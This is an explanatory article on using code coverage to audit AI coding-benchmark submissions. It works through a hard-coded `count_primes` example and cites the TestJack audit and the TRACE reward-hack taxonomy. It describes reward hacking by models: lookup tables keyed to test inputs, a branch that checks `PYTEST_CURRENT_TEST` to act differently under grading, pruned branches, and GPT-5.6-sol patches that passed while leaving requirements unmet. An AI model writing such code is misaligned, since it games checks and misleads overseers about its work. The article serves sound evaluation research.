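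Exclusions can also come from patterns in a configuration file such as `pyproject.toml` or `.coveragerc`, which the patch may have edited. Coverage.py's documentation includes `raise NotImplementedError` as an example pattern. Excluding that line is reasonable where it marks a method for subclasses to fill in, but it would also hide a fallback that contains only that line. Since version 7.10.0, coverage.py has also excluded by default any line containing only `...`, another common placeholder.

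These exclusions affect only the report. The raw data still records what ran, so a grader can regenerate the report with a configuration that excludes nothing. The `exclude_lines` setting replaces the whole list of patterns, including the defaults. Settings that skip entire files, however, act during the run, so it is safest to use the grader's own configuration from the start.

### Gaps that are not there

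Other errors make a fallback look unexecuted when it ran. The most common probably occurs when a test runs the submission as a separate process, for instance to send it input and read its output. By default, Coverage.py measures only the process it starts, so the report can show zero coverage for the entire submission.

Coverage.py 7.10.0, from July 2025, made this much easier to fix. Batchelder's *Coverage 7.10.0* describes the old method as a complicated two-step process that led people to publish whole packages to handle it. Now the setting `patch = subprocess` alone starts measurement in child processes. The grader still has to turn on the `parallel` option, which gives each process its own data file, and merge the files with `coverage combine`. Branch measurement belongs in the configuration file too, since coverage.py's *Measuring subprocesses* warns that child processes don't see command-line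 options.

A process also has to end properly, because coverage.py normally writes its data on exit. Coverage.py's *Managing processes* gives settings for programs that stop on a termination signal or call `os._exit()`, which quits Python abruptly. If the test kills the process outright, as it might after a timeout, the data can be incomplete or missing. A slow fallback that was running when the test killed it could then appear never to have run.

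Old data causes the opposite error. Coverage.py records executed lines by number. If a grader measures several submissions in the same directory without running `coverage erase` between them, a line number left over from one submission can mark an unrelated line in the next as executed.

Some submissions also behave differently from run to run because of random numbers, timing or the order in which threads finish. Yao and colleagues tell the agent to fix random seeds where it can and to run suspicious test suites three times. Before claiming that no test reaches the fallback, a grader should check that this holds in every run. If the fallback ran in only one of three runs, it is better to report that than to pick one run's result.

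### Tools for other languages

The agent's instructions name tools for four language groups, and the tools don't all measure the same thing.

| Language | Tool | Branch outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Python | coverage.py with `--branch`, or pytest-cov with `--cov-branch` | yes, between lines |
| Go | `go test -coverprofile` | no, statements only |
| Rust | `cargo llvm-cov` | only with a nightly compiler; lines and regions otherwise |
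| JavaScript and TypeScript | c8, nyc, Vitest or Jest | yes |

TypeScript compiles to JavaScript before it runs, so the grader needs source maps, files that link the compiled code to the original lines. For Rust, cargo-llvm-cov's optional branch coverage requires the nightly compiler, but the standard region counts already show when a fallback that shares a line with other code has not executed.

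Go's coverage profiles record statements and blocks, not branches. rillig (2018), in *cmd/cover*, asked the Go developers for branch coverage, but they have since closed the request. Tools such as gobce, which requires Go 1.26 or later, can only estimate branch coverage from these profiles. If the original `count_primes` were written in Go, the report would still reveal the unexecuted fallback, because the fallback consists of separate statements that would all show zero. But in the version where the model puts a table in front of existing code, a Go report on the added lines would show 100% coverage and no missing branch, so the grader would also have to check the rest of the function.

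Go's defaults also limit what the report covers. `go test` measures only the package under test unless the grader adds `-coverpkg`, so the report may omit code that the patch adds elsewhere. Go's *Coverage profiling support for integration tests* explains that, since Go 1.20, programmers can also measure a separately run program by building it with `go build -cover`. But in the user-group thread *Test coverage*, a programmer whose tests launched such programs found that the ordinary report left out their data, although the data files existed. The report also omits files for other operating systems. A contributor to a discussion of Go's coverage tooling points out that a package can show 100% coverage on Linux even though the tool doesn't count a 500-line function in the package's Windows file.

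### A feature without its database column

One of the Go submissions that Yao and colleagues audited shows how little code a passing test may execute. In this SWE-bench Pro task, the model, GPT-5.6-sol, had to make the music server Navidrome keep track of each album's image files so that listeners' apps could show alternate covers. The first requirement was to add a database column for the image paths and then rescan the whole music library.

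The benchmark graded this with a single test, `TestScanner`. Its one changed assertion checked that scanning a directory now collected the filename `cover.jpg`. The submission collected it and added a field for image paths to the program's album type, but it left out the migration, the code that adds the corresponding column to the database. The program therefore referred to a column that didn't exist. The submission still passed because collecting a filename in memory doesn't need a database.

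In the audit, the grading test ran only 6.7% of the lines that the patch had added and left seven of the eight requirements unexercised. Coverage could not reveal the missing migration, since a tool can't list lines that nobody wrote, but it could show that passing the test provided almost no evidence about most of the patch. A new test then confirmed the defect by running the server's own migrations on a temporary database and checking for the column. The reference solution passed and the submission failed. Some of Navidrome's existing tests also failed on the submission, with errors about the missing column, but the benchmark hadn't selected them for grading.

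### From a gap to a refuted pass

The audit typically reaches a verdict through a new test like that one. Yao and colleagues' system, TestJack, keeps three copies of the repository: one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with neither. An auditing agent based on GPT-5.5 splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the grading tests cover. It then looks for unexecuted branches and other faults, partly with mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to the code to see whether any test fails.

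A suspicion counts for nothing until the agent has turned it into a test. If Q(P) is the set of requirements in the task description P, R[G] the repository with the reference solution and R[s] the repository with the submission, the test t must satisfy

t checks some q ∈ Q(P), t(R[G]) = pass, and t(R[s]) = fail.

A second agent reviews each test against the task description alone and rejects any test that demands something the description doesn't, so that a submission isn't penalised merely for differing from the reference solution. TestJack refutes a submission if it fails at least one valid test. However, if most of the models with passing submissions skip a requirement that the description only implies, TestJack attributes the failure to the description rather than the submission.

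The full audit's overall refutation rate of 34.4% hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing | Refuted | Share refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
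| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |

DeepSWE accounts for about four fifths of the refutations, and without it the overall rate would be 18.6%. SWE-Marathon has the highest rate, but its 28 submissions cover only two tasks, so the rate is weak evidence about the whole benchmark. The 7.6% rate on SWE-bench Verified is based on far more data, but all those submissions came from one model, GPT-5.6-sol.

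Auditing every submission this way is expensive. A cheaper version first writes extra tests for each task, then audits a random sample of the submissions that pass them and runs the tests from those audits on the rest. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, it recovered 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at 15.4% of the cost. It also refuted many submissions that the full audit had accepted, so the two agreed on only 49.2% of the cheaper version's refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute this disagreement mainly to ambiguous task descriptions.

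The 34.4% figure is for the whole audit, which used coverage as only one of its sources of evidence. Yao and colleagues don't break the refutations down by what first raised the agent's suspicion, so the results don't show how many a coverage report alone would have led to. A coverage report would probably not have flagged the DeepSWE submission that cut the end off a gzip stream, because the test had to run the line that did the cutting to pass.

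## What an unexecuted, unreachable or missing fallback tells a grader

After the grading tests, the coverage report for `count_primes` shows that none of the fallback's five lines ran. A grader may want to conclude that the submission is illegitimate, but the full argument for that has five premises:

1. No grading test ran the fallback.
2. Some input that the task allows would run it.
3. The task settles what the result for that input should be.
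4. The fallback returns something else.
5. The model wrote the special case to earn the score without doing the task.

Coverage supports only premise 1. If premises 2 to 4 also hold, the submission is wrong. It is reward hacking only if premise 5 holds as well.

There may be no allowed input that reaches the fallback. If the description limited n to 10, 100 or 1000, the table would be a complete solution, and the code after it wouldn't matter.

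The task description may also not specify the right answer. Yao and colleagues found that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE had at least one requirement that the description never stated and most models skipped. One of these tasks asked for a flag showing whether a scrolling log is following its newest entries. The description didn't say what the flag should be when automatic scrolling is off, and the official tests checked its initial value only with automatic scrolling on. When it is off, the reference solution initially sets the flag to false, while all 30 audited submissions set it to true. Both values fit the description, so the difference isn't evidence against the submissions.

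A coverage report can't establish premise 4, though that is the easiest premise to mistakenly infer from one. The report would look the same if the fallback tried every divisor up to the square root of k and was therefore correct for every n.

Yao and colleagues tell their auditing agent to "label mechanisms, not motives" unless the model explicitly stated its motive. If the evidence is ambiguous, the agent must call a submission overfitted and incomplete rather than a reward hack. To call it a reward hack, the agent needs explicit evidence, such as a check for the test environment or values in the code that match the tests. Matching values don't count if the task specifies them.

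What does follow from premise 1 is that the tests give no direct evidence about the fallback's behaviour. With the special case held fixed, the tests give the same results whatever the fallback computes, so

Pr(pass | fallback correct but never run) = Pr(pass | fallback broken and never run).

Passing the tests therefore shouldn't change a grader's odds that the fallback works. Other evidence still can, such as reading the code or knowing how often this model gets similar tasks right. The equation also means that a developer can't cite the passing tests to defend the fallback.

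### Five labels for an unexecuted branch

The auditing agent gives every unexecuted branch one of five labels. Here is an example of each that might appear in a version of `count_primes`.

The label `DEAD` means unreachable:

```python
if n <= 2:
    return 0
if n == 2:
    return 0
```

Any integer equal to 2 has already met the first condition, so the second `return` can't run. The agent must give this kind of argument before it uses the label.

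`SPEC_REQUIRED_UNTESTED` is for behaviour that the task description requires and no test exercises. The original fallback belongs here:

```python
count = 0
for k in range(2, n):
    if all(k == d or k % d for d in (2, 3, 5, 7)):
        count += 1
return count
```

Yao and colleagues consider unexecuted fallbacks the most valuable category. The agent must run such a branch itself before judging it, because a correct fallback would get the same label. A test at n = 122 would fail here but pass with a correct fallback.

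`DEFENSIVE_OK` covers sensible precautions that the task didn't ask for:

```python
if not isinstance(n, int):
    raise TypeError("n must be an integer")
```

The agent still checks that the precaution doesn't hide errors. Wrapping the whole function in `try` with `except Exception: return 0` would also look defensive, but would turn any crash in the fallback into a wrong answer.

`SPECULATIVE` means that nobody requested the feature:

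```python
if as_text:
    return f"{count} primes below {n}"
```

In this version, the model added an `as_text` option. The agent notes the extra option and tests it only if it could corrupt something the task requires.

Finally, `SUSPICIOUS` marks a branch whose condition refers to traces of testing:

```python
if "PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST" not in os.environ:
    return 0
```

Pytest sets this environment variable while it runs a test, so the condition is false during grading and `return 0` never runs. An ordinary user would get 0 for every n.

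The agent has to pick one label per branch, although the original fallback arguably fits two. The fallback runs only when n is missing from a table whose keys are exactly the test inputs, and the agent's instructions list that pattern as a sign of fitting the tests. They also recommend changing a special-cased input slightly and checking the output. The table returns 168 at n = 1000, but the fallback returns 231 at n = 1001, where the answer should still be 168 because 1000 isn't prime. Changing 10 to 11 or 100 to 101 doesn't expose the error, because the fallback is correct there.

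Only some of these labels count as defects. The agent may report unreachable code and suspicious branches, but it may report a required branch only if it fails a test. It records reasonable defences only for information. Another rule downgrades any finding to a note if no test demonstrates it. Unreachable code can't fail a test, so it presumably ends up as a note too.

### How aviation sorts unexecuted code

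Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which code those tests ran. The measurement either shows that the tests are adequate or leads to better ones, according to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015). The standard classifies unexecuted code by cause: missing tests, faulty requirements, dead or otherwise extraneous code, and deliberately deactivated code.

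NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the handbook for the agency's software projects, lists the same four causes and requires the project manager to act on each. Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools, lists the usual actions in its guidance on DO-178B, the standard's previous edition.

| Cause | What it means | Usual action | Closest TestJack label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test missing | a requirement covers the code, but no test does | add a test | required but untested |
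| Requirement missing | the code does something essential that no requirement mentions | add a requirement and tests | sometimes reasonable defence |
| Extraneous or dead code | no requirement covers the code, and the software doesn't need it | remove the code | unreachable, or unrequested extra |
| Deactivated code | the code is meant to run only in certain configurations | show that such a configuration exists | none |

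NASA uses "dead" in yet another sense. It would count the `as_text` branch as extraneous or dead code because the branch implements no requirement, even though any caller can run it.

TestJack has no label for deactivated code, which a grader will meet in practice. If a submission has separate branches for Windows and Linux and the benchmark runs in a Linux container, the Windows branch can't run there, however good it is. The aviation list has nothing like `SUSPICIOUS`. It seems to be written for programmers who want the software to work, whereas training may have rewarded a model for any code that passes.

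Two of the four causes of a coverage gap are faults in the tests or the requirements, and none of the four implies that the code gives wrong results. To find out whether it does, someone has to add the missing test and run it. NASA lets a project leave extraneous or deactivated code untested, though it suggests making sure that such code can't run by accident. Benchmarks with a fixed test suite usually don't require anyone to explain a gap before the score counts.

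### How much code goes unexecuted anyway

An unexecuted branch would be stronger evidence of a problem if ordinary programs rarely had one. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common unexecuted branches are. The paper is about predicting errors from disagreement between several solutions to the same task, and it reports coverage as a check on the inputs. Four models, all now fairly old, wrote ten Python solutions to each task in LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competitive programming problems. The researchers then ran every solution on ten inputs per task.

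| Model | Tasks solved at first attempt | Lines unexecuted | Branches unexecuted | Runs that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.8% | 6.3% | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.2% | 6.3% | 11.1% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.5% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 8.3% | 12.1% | 20.1% |

These figures come from running both correct and incorrect solutions on random variations of the benchmark's tests, rather than from running passing solutions on their grading tests. A crash also skips the code that would have run next, so passing solutions may well have smaller gaps. But contest programs are short and self-contained, and patches to large repositories can have much bigger gaps. In the Navidrome submission, the grading test missed 93.3% of the added lines.

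Claude Opus 4.5 solved far more tasks than GPT-3.5-Turbo, yet its programs had slightly more unexecuted code. Claude may write more checks for unusual inputs, though He and colleagues don't test this. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but nothing in the table suggests that more unexecuted code is a sign of worse code.

The percentages pool the lines and branches of all solutions, so they don't show how many solutions had at least one gap. If a program has ten branch outcomes, each with an independent 12% chance of being missed, the chance of at least one gap is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. Real gaps tend to cluster, because missing one branch means missing everything inside it, so the true share is probably lower. Still, a grader who flagged every submission with an unexecuted branch would flag a lot of sound code. Flagging only an unexecuted general fallback makes more sense.

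### What a flag is worth

Even that narrower flag can be wrong most of the time. Suppose 5% of 1,000 passing solutions have a broken fallback. The flag catches 90% of those, but also 30% of the sound solutions, because their correct fallbacks happened not to run. It would then flag 45 broken solutions and 285 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken fallback | 45 | 5 | 50 |
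| Sound | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 330 flagged solutions (13.6%) are broken. The flag misses five other broken solutions because a test ran their fallbacks, but only on inputs where the fallbacks happen to be correct, as `count_primes` is at n = 3.

The flag is still informative. It is three times as likely to appear on a broken solution as on a sound one (0.9 / 0.3), so it triples the odds of a broken fallback, from 1:19 to 3:19. About one in seven flagged solutions has a broken fallback, compared with one in 20 of all solutions. But a grader who rejected every flagged solution without checking would reject 285 sound ones along with 45 broken ones.

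The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the flag caught only 10% of sound solutions, 32% of the flagged ones would be broken. If it still caught 30% of sound solutions but a fifth of all solutions had a broken fallback, the figure would be 43%. Nobody seems to have published the real values. The 34.4% in TestJack's audit can't serve as the base rate because it includes every kind of defect.

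### When there is no fallback to find

The model could also have left the fallback out:

```python
KNOWN = {10: 4, 100: 25, 1000: 168}

def count_primes(n):
    return KNOWN[n]
```

This passes all three grading tests but raises a `KeyError` for any other n. Every line runs and there is no branch to miss, so coverage.py reports 100%. The original submission was correct up to n = 121, but the tests ran only two of the seven lines in its body. Deleting its partly working fallback therefore raises line coverage of the body from 29% to 100%. Line and branch coverage are calculated only from code that exists, so neither shows whether that code does what the task requires.

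In *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a 2007 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Chilenski and Kurtz draw the requirements and the program as two overlapping shapes. The part of the program outside the requirements is behaviour nobody specified, and code coverage will generally find it. The part of the requirements outside the program is behaviour nobody implemented, which is almost the whole task when the code is `return KNOWN[n]`. Code coverage generally won't find this missing behaviour, so DO-178B also calls for an analysis of which requirements the tests cover.

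Omissions in real submissions can be much harder to spot. One DeepSWE task was to add a new kind of cookie store to HTTPX, a Python library for making web requests. The store had to work anywhere the library accepts cookies, but the official tests supplied it only when creating a client, never with an individual request. Yao and colleagues found that 9 of the 42 passing submissions crashed when the store was supplied with a request, because they passed it to old code that couldn't read it. The reference solution converts the cookies first. The nine patches had no such step, so a coverage report couldn't list it as unexecuted. TestJack wrote the test that exposed the crashes by comparing the task description with the official tests, before examining any submission.

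Leaving code out is a recognised form of reward hacking. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, sort hacks into 54 types for a dataset called TRACE. One group, "coverage gaming", means implementing only the code paths that the tests use. It has five forms:

- Partial implementation includes only the paths that the tests exercise.
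- Branch pruning removes conditional branches that no test reaches.
- Edge case omission deliberately ignores unusual inputs that the tests don't cover.
- Error path skipping leaves out the handling of untested errors.
- Dead code insertion adds unused blocks to make the solution look more complete.

Only dead code insertion leaves unexecuted code that a coverage tool can report. The other forms leave the tool less code to count, and branch pruning can raise a low coverage figure to 100%. `return KNOWN[n]` is a partial implementation that also fits TRACE's separate type for hard-coded outputs.

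Someone who reads the code alongside the task is more likely to notice what is missing. In the TRACE experiments, language models did this with records of whole coding sessions. The best, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score (which combines missed hacks and false alarms) of 45% at spotting hacks in single sessions and 63% when it could compare several. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions on request and software engineers checked them, so the dataset doesn't show how often models game coverage in practice.

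### Covering the prompt instead of the code

Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, propose measuring which parts of the task description the tests cover. Their example is a function `rounded_avg(n, m)`, which should average the integers from n to m, round the result and return it in binary. If n is greater than m, it should return −1. A faulty implementation might leave out that last rule:

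```python
def rounded_avg(n, m):
    how_many = m - n + 1
    total = 0
    for k in range(n, m + 1):
        total += k
    return bin(round(total / how_many))
```

A single test with n = 1 and m = 5 runs every line and takes both branch outcomes of the loop. A test with n = 7 and m = 5 would expose the fault, because the function returns `'0b0'` instead of −1, but it wouldn't increase line or branch coverage. Prime path coverage would have required a test that skips the loop, which happens only when n is greater than m. It would have exposed this fault by luck, though, and wouldn't help with `return KNOWN[n]`, which has only one path.

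Prompt coverage starts by splitting the description into a set of requirements, 𝓡 = {R₁, …, Rₙ}. A language model then reads the requirements and a test T, and the method measures how surprising the model finds the statement that T follows from them. Call this surprise H(T | 𝓡). Next, the method boosts the model's attention to one requirement, Rᵢ, and measures again. The test covers Rᵢ if the surprise falls by enough:

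H(T | 𝓡 with Rᵢ emphasised) − H(T | 𝓡) < τ,

where τ is a threshold of zero or less, tuned on a few examples. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. In the example, the tests with n no greater than m leave the rule about −1 uncovered.

To see whether this helps find faults, Tambon and colleagues collected incorrect solutions that had passed a small set of tests. They then had a model write more tests, giving it either the faulty code with the unexecuted lines marked or the task description with the uncovered requirements marked. They counted a fault as detected if a new test failed on the faulty solution and passed on correct ones.

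| Faulty solutions | Guided by code coverage | Guided by prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 88 from HumanEval+ | 16 detected (18.2%) | 43 detected (48.9%) |
| 68 from LiveCodeBench | 16 detected (23.5%) | 39 detected (57.4%) |

Tests guided by code coverage reached more of the faults than these figures suggest. On HumanEval+, they made 54 of the 88 faulty solutions behave differently from a correct one, but detected only 16 of those 54 faults. In the other 38 cases the tests must have expected the wrong result, perhaps because the model based its expectations on the faulty code it was given. The two guides also found partly different faults, and nine across both benchmarks were found only with code coverage.

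The method needs access to a model's internals, so the researchers could use only open models. They tested it only on short Python tasks and caution that attention may not reflect how a model reasons.

Prompt coverage probably wouldn't catch `return KNOWN[n]` either. The description of `count_primes` contains essentially one requirement, to return the number of primes below n, and a test at n = 10 already addresses it. The three grading tests alone could therefore give complete prompt coverage, even though the function crashes on every other input.

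## Why an executed fallback may still be wrong

Adding a test at n = 20 to the grading tests gives `count_primes` full line and branch coverage. The function correctly returns 8, so all four tests pass. But the fallback is still wrong at n = 122.

### From a fault to a failing test

Running faulty code is only the first step towards exposing the fault. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller describe three steps that lead to a wrong output: the input must make the faulty code run, the code must put wrong data into the program's state, and that data must reach an output. They trace the idea to work by Morell in 1984 and by Richardson and Thompson in 1988.

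Later researchers added a fourth condition, because an automated test may check only part of the output. Johnson-Matthews (2024), in *Model-driven Test Design*, a set of lecture slides for Ammann and Offutt's textbook *Introduction to Software Testing*, lists all four:

- Reachability: the test reaches the faulty code.
- Infection: the program's state becomes incorrect.
- Propagation: the incorrect state makes some output or final state incorrect.
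- Revealability: the tester observes part of what is incorrect.

Coverage shows only that code ran, not that it ran correctly. In `count_primes`, the list of divisors wrongly stops at 7. A test at n = 20 reaches that list, but no number below 20 needs a larger divisor, so every value the program computes is correct. At n = 122, the loop reaches k = 121, where the condition on line 5 is true when it should be false, so `count` ends up one too high. Nothing later corrects it, and the function returns 31. A test that expects 30 would fail, but a test that only checks for a positive number would pass.

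Baral and Offutt, in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, call a test blind if it causes a wrong output and misses it. In one of their examples, a test of a sorting function checks only whether the result is in order, so for the input 5, 3, 4 it would accept 3, 3, 3. In a preliminary study, 28 of the 93 tests that made a faulty program produce a wrong output still passed. Full-time testers wrote blind tests more often than undergraduates did (9 of 17 compared with 4 of 30), though these numbers are small. In the paper's main studies, the share of blind tests ranged from 39% to 95%.

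The grading tests for `count_primes` compare one exact number, so they fail if an executed fallback returns a wrong count. Tests of a large patch can more easily miss an executed fallback's errors, because the patch may change files, database rows and messages that no assertion checks.

### A fallback that runs on every call and changes nothing

A fallback can also produce a wrong answer that never leaves the function. Suppose the model had submitted this version:

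```python
KNOWN = {10: 4, 100: 25, 1000: 168}

def slow(n):
    count = 0
    for k in range(2, n):
        if all(k == d or k % d for d in (2, 3, 5, 7)):
            count += 1
    return count

def count_primes(n):
    return KNOWN.get(n, slow(n))
```

The dictionary method `get` returns the table's entry for n if there is one and its second argument otherwise. Python evaluates both arguments before it calls `get`, so `slow(n)` runs even when n is in the table. At n = 1000, `slow` runs its whole loop and returns 231, but `get` finds 1000 in the table and returns 168 instead.

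The grading tests alone now cover all 9 lines and all 4 branch outcomes in the file. The original submission had the same table, faulty loop and test results, but the tests ran none of its fallback. A programmer could easily write the new version by accident. Its table makes a poor fast path because it saves no time.

The tests check only that `slow` finishes without an error. All three would fail if its body were `raise NotImplementedError`, but they would pass if it were `return 0`. *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (2017) compared ten new ways of checking a program's state with two existing ones, and found that looking only for exceptions, as these tests do for `slow`, was not effective at revealing failures. Checking part of the state revealed nearly as many failures as checking all of it.

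A grader can detect a discarded result by replacing the body of `slow` with `return 0` and running the grading tests again. If they all still pass, they don't depend on what `slow` returns. Researchers call code pseudo-tested if the tests execute it but have the same outcome when it is removed. *Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2026) gives the example of a Java method that builds an XML tag from a name and some content. Its only test checks that the result contains the closing tag. The test runs the line that adds the content but would still pass without that line.

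Maton and colleagues compared three ways of finding code that tests run but don't check, using 30 Java classes. The fastest method removes statements one at a time, or replaces their values with defaults, and took a median of 19.9 seconds. The other two trace which code influences an assertion, and took medians of 273.2 and 5,957.1 seconds. The fastest method also flagged the most weakly tested code, where the tests caught a median of 32% of small deliberate faults, compared with 76% and 50% in the code the other methods flagged.

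### When errors cancel out

Sometimes the program uses the wrong value and still gives the right answer. Suppose the task asked only whether the number of primes below n is odd. At n = 150, the faulty fallback counts 37 instead of 35 because it includes 121 and 143. Both totals are odd, so the answer is correct. Voas and Miller say such an error has been cancelled. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) uses the term "failed error propagation" for wrong states that never reach a point where anyone observes them.

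Cancellation is more likely when many inputs map to few outputs. Voas and Miller suggest comparing the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs, and taking extra care where it is high. A function that returns only true or false has a very high ratio, so its tests need more inputs.

These examples fail at different points:

| Version and test | Runs the faulty code | Wrong state | Wrong output | Test fails |
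|---|---|---|---|---|
| original, n = 1000 | no | no | no | no |
| original, n = 20 | yes | no | no | no |
| `KNOWN.get`, n = 1000 | yes | yes | no | no |
| odd or even, n = 150 | yes | yes | no | no |
| original, n = 122, expects a positive number | yes | yes | yes | no |
| original, n = 122, expects 30 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A coverage report on each test alone would show a gap at the fault only in the first row.

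Voas (1992), in *PIE*, presented a way to estimate how likely it is that each step happens. The name stands for propagation, infection and execution. Voas and Miller describe the procedure for one location in a program, such as an assignment or a condition:

1. Run the program on random inputs and record how often the location executes.
2. Make a small change to the location and record how often the program's data differ afterwards. If they differ in 345 of 1,000 executions, the estimate is 0.345.
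3. Pause the original program just after the location, overwrite a variable with a random value, and let the program continue. If the output changes in 3 of 10 attempts, the estimate is 0.3.

This requires no expected results, because it estimates how easily a fault at that location could hide, without judging whether there is one.

The fault in `count_primes` is already known, so the chance that a random test exposes it can be calculated exactly. If a tester picks n at random from 1 to 1,000, the condition on line 5 runs for 995 of those values. For 878 of them (122 to 999), the condition gives a wrong result at least once and the function always returns a wrong answer. A random test with an exact expected value therefore has an 87.8% chance of exposing the fault. If the tester picks from 1 to 121, the chance is zero, although the test would still run the fallback for every input except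 10 and 100.

### What a passing test is evidence for

It would be too strong to say that running the fallback says nothing about whether it works. The test at n = 20 rules out `return 0`, for example, and any fallback that never rejects a composite number. How much a pass should count depends on how often a broken fallback would pass too. If q is the probability that a broken fallback returns 8 at n = 20, then

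Pr(pass | correct) / Pr(pass | broken) = 1/q.

If a quarter of the broken fallbacks a grader might encounter would return 8 (q = 1/4), a pass multiplies the odds that the fallback is correct by four. But if the only alternative considered is a list of divisors that stops at 7, then q = 1, and passing this test or any other up to n = 121 doesn't change the odds.

The evidence that the fallback is correct comes from the assertion that compares its answer with 8. If a grader knows that the fallback produced the 8, coverage of its lines adds no evidence. In the `KNOWN.get` version, the fallback runs but no assertion checks its answer, so a passing test is evidence only that the fallback didn't crash or run forever.

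Coverage does help identify which code an assertion could have tested. The fallback in the original submission never ran, so the correct answer at n = 1000 must have come from the table. But a fallback can run without producing the answer, as the `KNOWN.get` example shows. Yao and colleagues apply this distinction in TestJack's second agent, which may count a requirement as covered only if an assertion establishes it. Running the relevant code incidentally, or during a test's setup, isn't enough.

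### A branch that always reported one failure

One submission they audited had a branch that ran during grading and gave the expected result but was still wrong. The SWE-bench Pro task came from Open Library, the Internet Archive's online book catalogue. Readers can attach notes to books, and the database identifies each note by its user, work and edition. When librarians merge two works, the program moves the notes from one to the other. If the same user already has a note on the same edition under the new work, the two notes conflict, because the database can't store both under one identifier.

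The task was to stop the program from losing notes in such conflicts and to report how many records it changed, deleted and failed to delete. The reference solution first tries to move all the notes together. If that fails, it moves them one at a time, leaving conflicting notes alone and adding one to the failure count for each conflicting note.

The official test had one note to move, and that note conflicted with an existing one. It expected no changed records, no deleted records and one failure, with both notes still in the database. The submission, by GPT-5.6-sol, abandoned the whole update whenever there was a conflict and returned the constant 1 as the number of failures. For the tested input, that is indistinguishable from the reference solution:

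| Notes to move | Reference solution | Submission |
|---|---|---|
| one that conflicts | 1 failure, nothing moves | 1 failure, nothing moves |
| three that conflict | 3 failures, nothing moves | 1 failure, nothing moves |
| one that conflicts and one that doesn't | 1 failure, one note moves | 1 failure, nothing moves |

The official test checked the actual contents of the database, so it would have detected a deleted note. But it used only the one kind of input for which the constant is right, much as a test at n = 20 uses an input for which four divisors are enough.

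The submission failed all three of TestJack's new tests, while the reference solution passed them. One test varied the number of conflicts, and another combined a conflicting note with one that could move. The third called the function that moves notes one at a time. Because the submission hadn't changed that function, it still deleted conflicting notes.

Yao and colleagues caution that a reader could take the task's wording as permission to cancel the whole update, because it described the example conflict as recording "one failure" and asked for notes to remain completely unchanged in a conflict. They therefore rely on the mixed update and the unchanged function to show that the submission departed from the task, and don't treat the constant as proof of deliberate gaming. Their heading for the case is "reward hacking", but they say they make no claim about the model's intent or whether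 it knew of the hidden tests.

### The dispute over coverage and fault detection

Researchers have long disagreed about whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. A suite with more tests will usually cover more code and also find more faults, so the two can rise together even if coverage itself contributes little. In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes published *Coverage is not strongly correlated with test suite effectiveness*, a result that Rahman and colleagues describe as applying once suite size is controlled for. They also cite a study from the same year by René Just and colleagues, which found that a suite's ability to catch real faults correlates more strongly with its ability to catch small artificial ones than with its statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage. Maton and colleagues cite a finding that a suite written to achieve statement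 coverage may detect only 10% of faults.

A newer problem is that coverage may hardly vary among tests written by language models. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had ten model configurations write tests for 100 Python classes with four different prompts. Among the suites that ran successfully, coverage was close to its maximum for every combination of model and prompt, so it couldn't be used to tell which tests were better. The share of artificial faults that the tests caught varied somewhat more, with averages from 90.2% to 96.2% across the ten configurations. In practice, the suites differed more in whether they ran at all.

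Rahman and colleagues avoided the problem of suite size by keeping the tests and their coverage the same. In the test suites of eleven open-source Java projects, they switched off increasing numbers of assertions in random order. A switched-off assertion still ran with the same arguments, but the test ignored its result. They then measured how many artificial faults, such as altered arithmetic or return values, the suites caught.

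| Project | Faults caught with all assertions | Faults caught with none |
|---|---|---|
| commons-csv | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| commons-cli | 90.6% | 48.6% |
| commons-codec | 89.4% | 26.9% |
| jsoup | 54.1% | 33.3% |
| jfreechart | 27.7% | 14.4% |

Fault detection fell in all eleven projects, although coverage stayed the same. Without working assertions, the suites still caught between 10.0% and 59.6% of the faults, mainly because some faults caused exceptions. This gives a rough idea of how many faults tests can catch by running code without checking its results. They may catch fewer in a fallback like the one in `count_primes`, which fails by returning a plausible number.

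Even if test suites with higher coverage found far more faults on average, that wouldn't show whether a particular fallback is correct. The suite with tests at 10, 20, 100 and 1000 has full coverage and still misses the fault at 122.

### Reversing decisions to see whether the tests notice

Rahman and colleagues built Veritas, a tool that checks whether tests would fail if the code they cover changed. For each covered branch outcome, Veritas makes a copy of the program in which the branch always goes the other way, then reruns the tests that reached the original outcome. It counts that outcome as checked if the change alters the program's execution path, a test that previously passed now fails, and the tool can attribute the failure to that outcome.

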